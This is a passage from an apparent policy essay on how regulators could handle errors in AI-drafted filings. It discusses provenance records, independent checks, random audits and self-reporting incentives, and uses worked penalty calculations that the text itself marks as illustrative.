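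Firms are likely to object to the cost. If each entry took a minute, a filing with 1,000 factual statements would take about 17 hours, or roughly $4,200 at $250 an hour. Most applicants could afford that, but the estimate covers only recording the entries. Reading the sources would take much longer, though firms should be doing that anyway.

Lawyers may have a stronger objection, which is that a detailed record could become evidence against the firm. If the entry for a false leak rate has no checker's name, an investigator can see that nobody checked it. Regulators could reduce this worry by treating a complete record as evidence of due diligence, as FERC's rule allows for companies that sell electricity.

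A record can also be wrong. The drafting tool might link a claim to a passage that doesn't support it, or an employee might mark hundreds of entries as checked without opening them. But a false entry is easier to find than a false sentence with no link, because a reviewer can check the linked passage directly. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw short source passages let through the fewest errors.

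An ordinary provenance record can't show what is missing from a filing. To catch omissions, the firm would also need someone, such as a toxicologist, to list the important findings and analyses in the sources before drafting began. The record would then show where each one appears in the filing or why the firm left it out. AutoIND's missing dose-formulation analysis would have appeared as an empty row in that record.

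### Independent checking before submission

Rules in several industries already require work to be checked by someone who did not do it. US law requires most listed companies to have an outside accounting firm audit their annual accounts. Nuclear quality rules require someone other than the original designer to verify a design, although that person may work for the same company. A regulator could require a similar check of the text that describes the accounts or the design.

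The Department of Energy's planned reviewing agent would do some of this. Liu and colleagues also suggest using AI to check briefs before lawyers file them. According to Calvert, the legal-technology writer Ken Crutchfield wants a complete review at the end of drafting that includes the "foundational facts".

Software could make part of this work very cheap. Demir found that one decision model, costing about one cent per 1,000 questions, matched the best ordinary language model at identifying what a cited case had decided. But when none of the listed rulings was right, even the most cautious decision model chose one 30 percent of the time. It also wrongly rejected about 26 percent of the questions that had a right answer, and a person would have to check each of those.

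An outside checker may not be independent. The firm pays her and may not hire her again if she delays the filing. She may also use the same model that wrote the draft. If she starts from the draft, she will miss most omissions. A regulator could require her to start from the source data and to send her findings to the agency as well as the firm. The check would then cost more, so it makes sense mainly for statements that could change the agency's decision.

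### When does checking pay for itself?

Suppose a thorough check costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a material error in a filing from 10 to 2 percent. The agency detects one such error in five. If the firm cares only about the expected penalty, the check is worth buying when the penalty exceeds:

*cost of check / (reduction in chance of error × chance of detection) = $50,000 / (0.08 × 0.20) = $3.125 million*

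These numbers are invented, but the formula shows how much depends on detection.

| Share of material errors the agency detects | Penalty needed to justify the check |
|---|---|
| 10% | $6.25 million |
| 20% | $3.125 million |
| 50% | $1.25 million |
| 100% | $625,000 |

The NRC's maximum daily penalty, $372,240, is below even the last figure. At a 20 percent detection rate, the agency would have to impose that maximum for nine days to make the check worthwhile.

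Firms have other reasons to check. A detected error can delay a permit or damage a reputation, and the $3.125 million can include those losses. According to Calvert, a federal judge sanctioned a lawyer at a national personal injury firm in 2025 over citations to eight nonexistent cases. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge cited that episode when refusing to let him appear in another case. Losing work this way probably worries lawyers more than a $2,500 fine does.

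The public's calculation is different because an undetected error can still do harm. For every 100 filings, the checks would cost $5 million and prevent eight material errors, or $625,000 per error prevented. That is cheap for an error that could let a reactor run without a safety margin, but expensive for one that would delay a minor permit by a week. When the potential harm is large and the agency can't detect errors or impose big penalties, it should require the check instead of relying on fines.

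### Random audits and errors that firms report themselves

Random audits raise the chance of detecting errors, even in filings that look ordinary. Suppose the agency audits one filing in ten against the underlying data, and each audit finds a material error 80 percent of the time. If audits and normal reviews miss errors independently, the overall chance of detection rises from 20 to 26.4 percent. The penalty needed to justify the $50,000 check then falls to about $2.4 million.

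Auditing half the filings would raise detection to 52 percent and lower the figure to $1.2 million, but few agencies have the staff for that. Sampling whole filings also wouldn't work well for a nuclear regulator that receives only a few reactor applications a year. Such a regulator could instead sample statements within each application. If 3 percent of the statements were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong statement. A provenance record would make checking the sample much faster, since the auditor would know where to look.

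Tax authorities already audit some returns at random, partly to estimate how many errors the rest contain. Agencies could audit AI-drafted filings at random for the same purpose, because counting the errors that reviewers happen to notice wouldn't give them that estimate.

Audits work better if firms also have a reason to report errors they find after filing. If a firm expects a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty for hiding an error is a fifth of the full penalty. On penalties alone, the firm would report the error only if doing so cut the penalty by more than 80 percent. Hiding a known error can also be a crime, so a smaller discount might be enough.

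The US Environmental Protection Agency offers a similar discount on fines for pollution. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but may still have to pay back any profit from the violation.

Too much leniency could encourage firms to file drafts before checking them. An agency could limit this by reducing penalties only for firms that checked the draft before filing and reported the error before anyone asked about it. Reports of AI errors would be especially valuable because one tool may make the same mistake for many firms. If a drug company reported that its drafting tool kept omitting an analysis, the agency could warn the tool's other users.

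### Small firms

A $50,000 check would add about 0.01 percent to the $500 million that NuScale spent on its application, but it could consume much of a small firm's budget for a filing. Penalties are also less effective against small firms. If a company can lose at most $500,000, the check saves it an expected $8,000 (0.08 × 0.20 × $500,000), and a penalty above that maximum loss would give it no reason to spend more.

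Making checks cheaper is therefore a better approach for these firms. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases can cost up to $100 per search, while Canadian litigants can look up most recent judgments in a free national database. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations against US court records. An agency could similarly publish its precedents in searchable form and provide a free tool that detects arithmetic errors and inconsistent tables.

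Exempting small firms altogether would be risky, since a wrong dose in a filing can harm a patient whatever the firm's size. It would be safer to scale the duty to the harm an error could cause, and to keep penalties proportionate, as the Texas proposal requires.

### Which errors would each duty catch?

The table matches the five options to the six kinds of error that AI drafts contain. The entries are judgements, because nobody has tested these duties on regulatory filings.

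| Duty | Errors it could catch | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI use | None directly, though it could prompt a closer review | All six kinds, if the review is no closer |
| Certifying sources | Invented sources and misreported ones | Omissions, misplaced emphasis and wrong numbers without a citation |
| Provenance record | Invented sources, misreported ones and wrong numbers | Misplaced emphasis, some errors of scope, and omissions unless it includes a list of required items |
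| Independent check | All six kinds, if the checker starts from the source data | Errors in the source data, and any that the drafter and checker both tend to miss |
| Random audit | The same errors as an independent check, but only in the sample | Everything outside the sample |

In the invented case of the reactor developer, disclosing the use of AI would not have revealed that the draft lacked the power-loss analysis. The manager who signed the draft could also have truthfully certified that every source in it existed and supported the text, because the missing analysis had no citation to check.

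An independent checker who compared the draft with the NRC's list of required analyses would probably have found the gap in minutes. The manager probably would have too, if her provenance record had included a row for each required analysis. But if the model had included the analysis and left out its finding that the safety margin was small, the row would have been filled in, and only someone who read the engineers' results would have noticed the omission.
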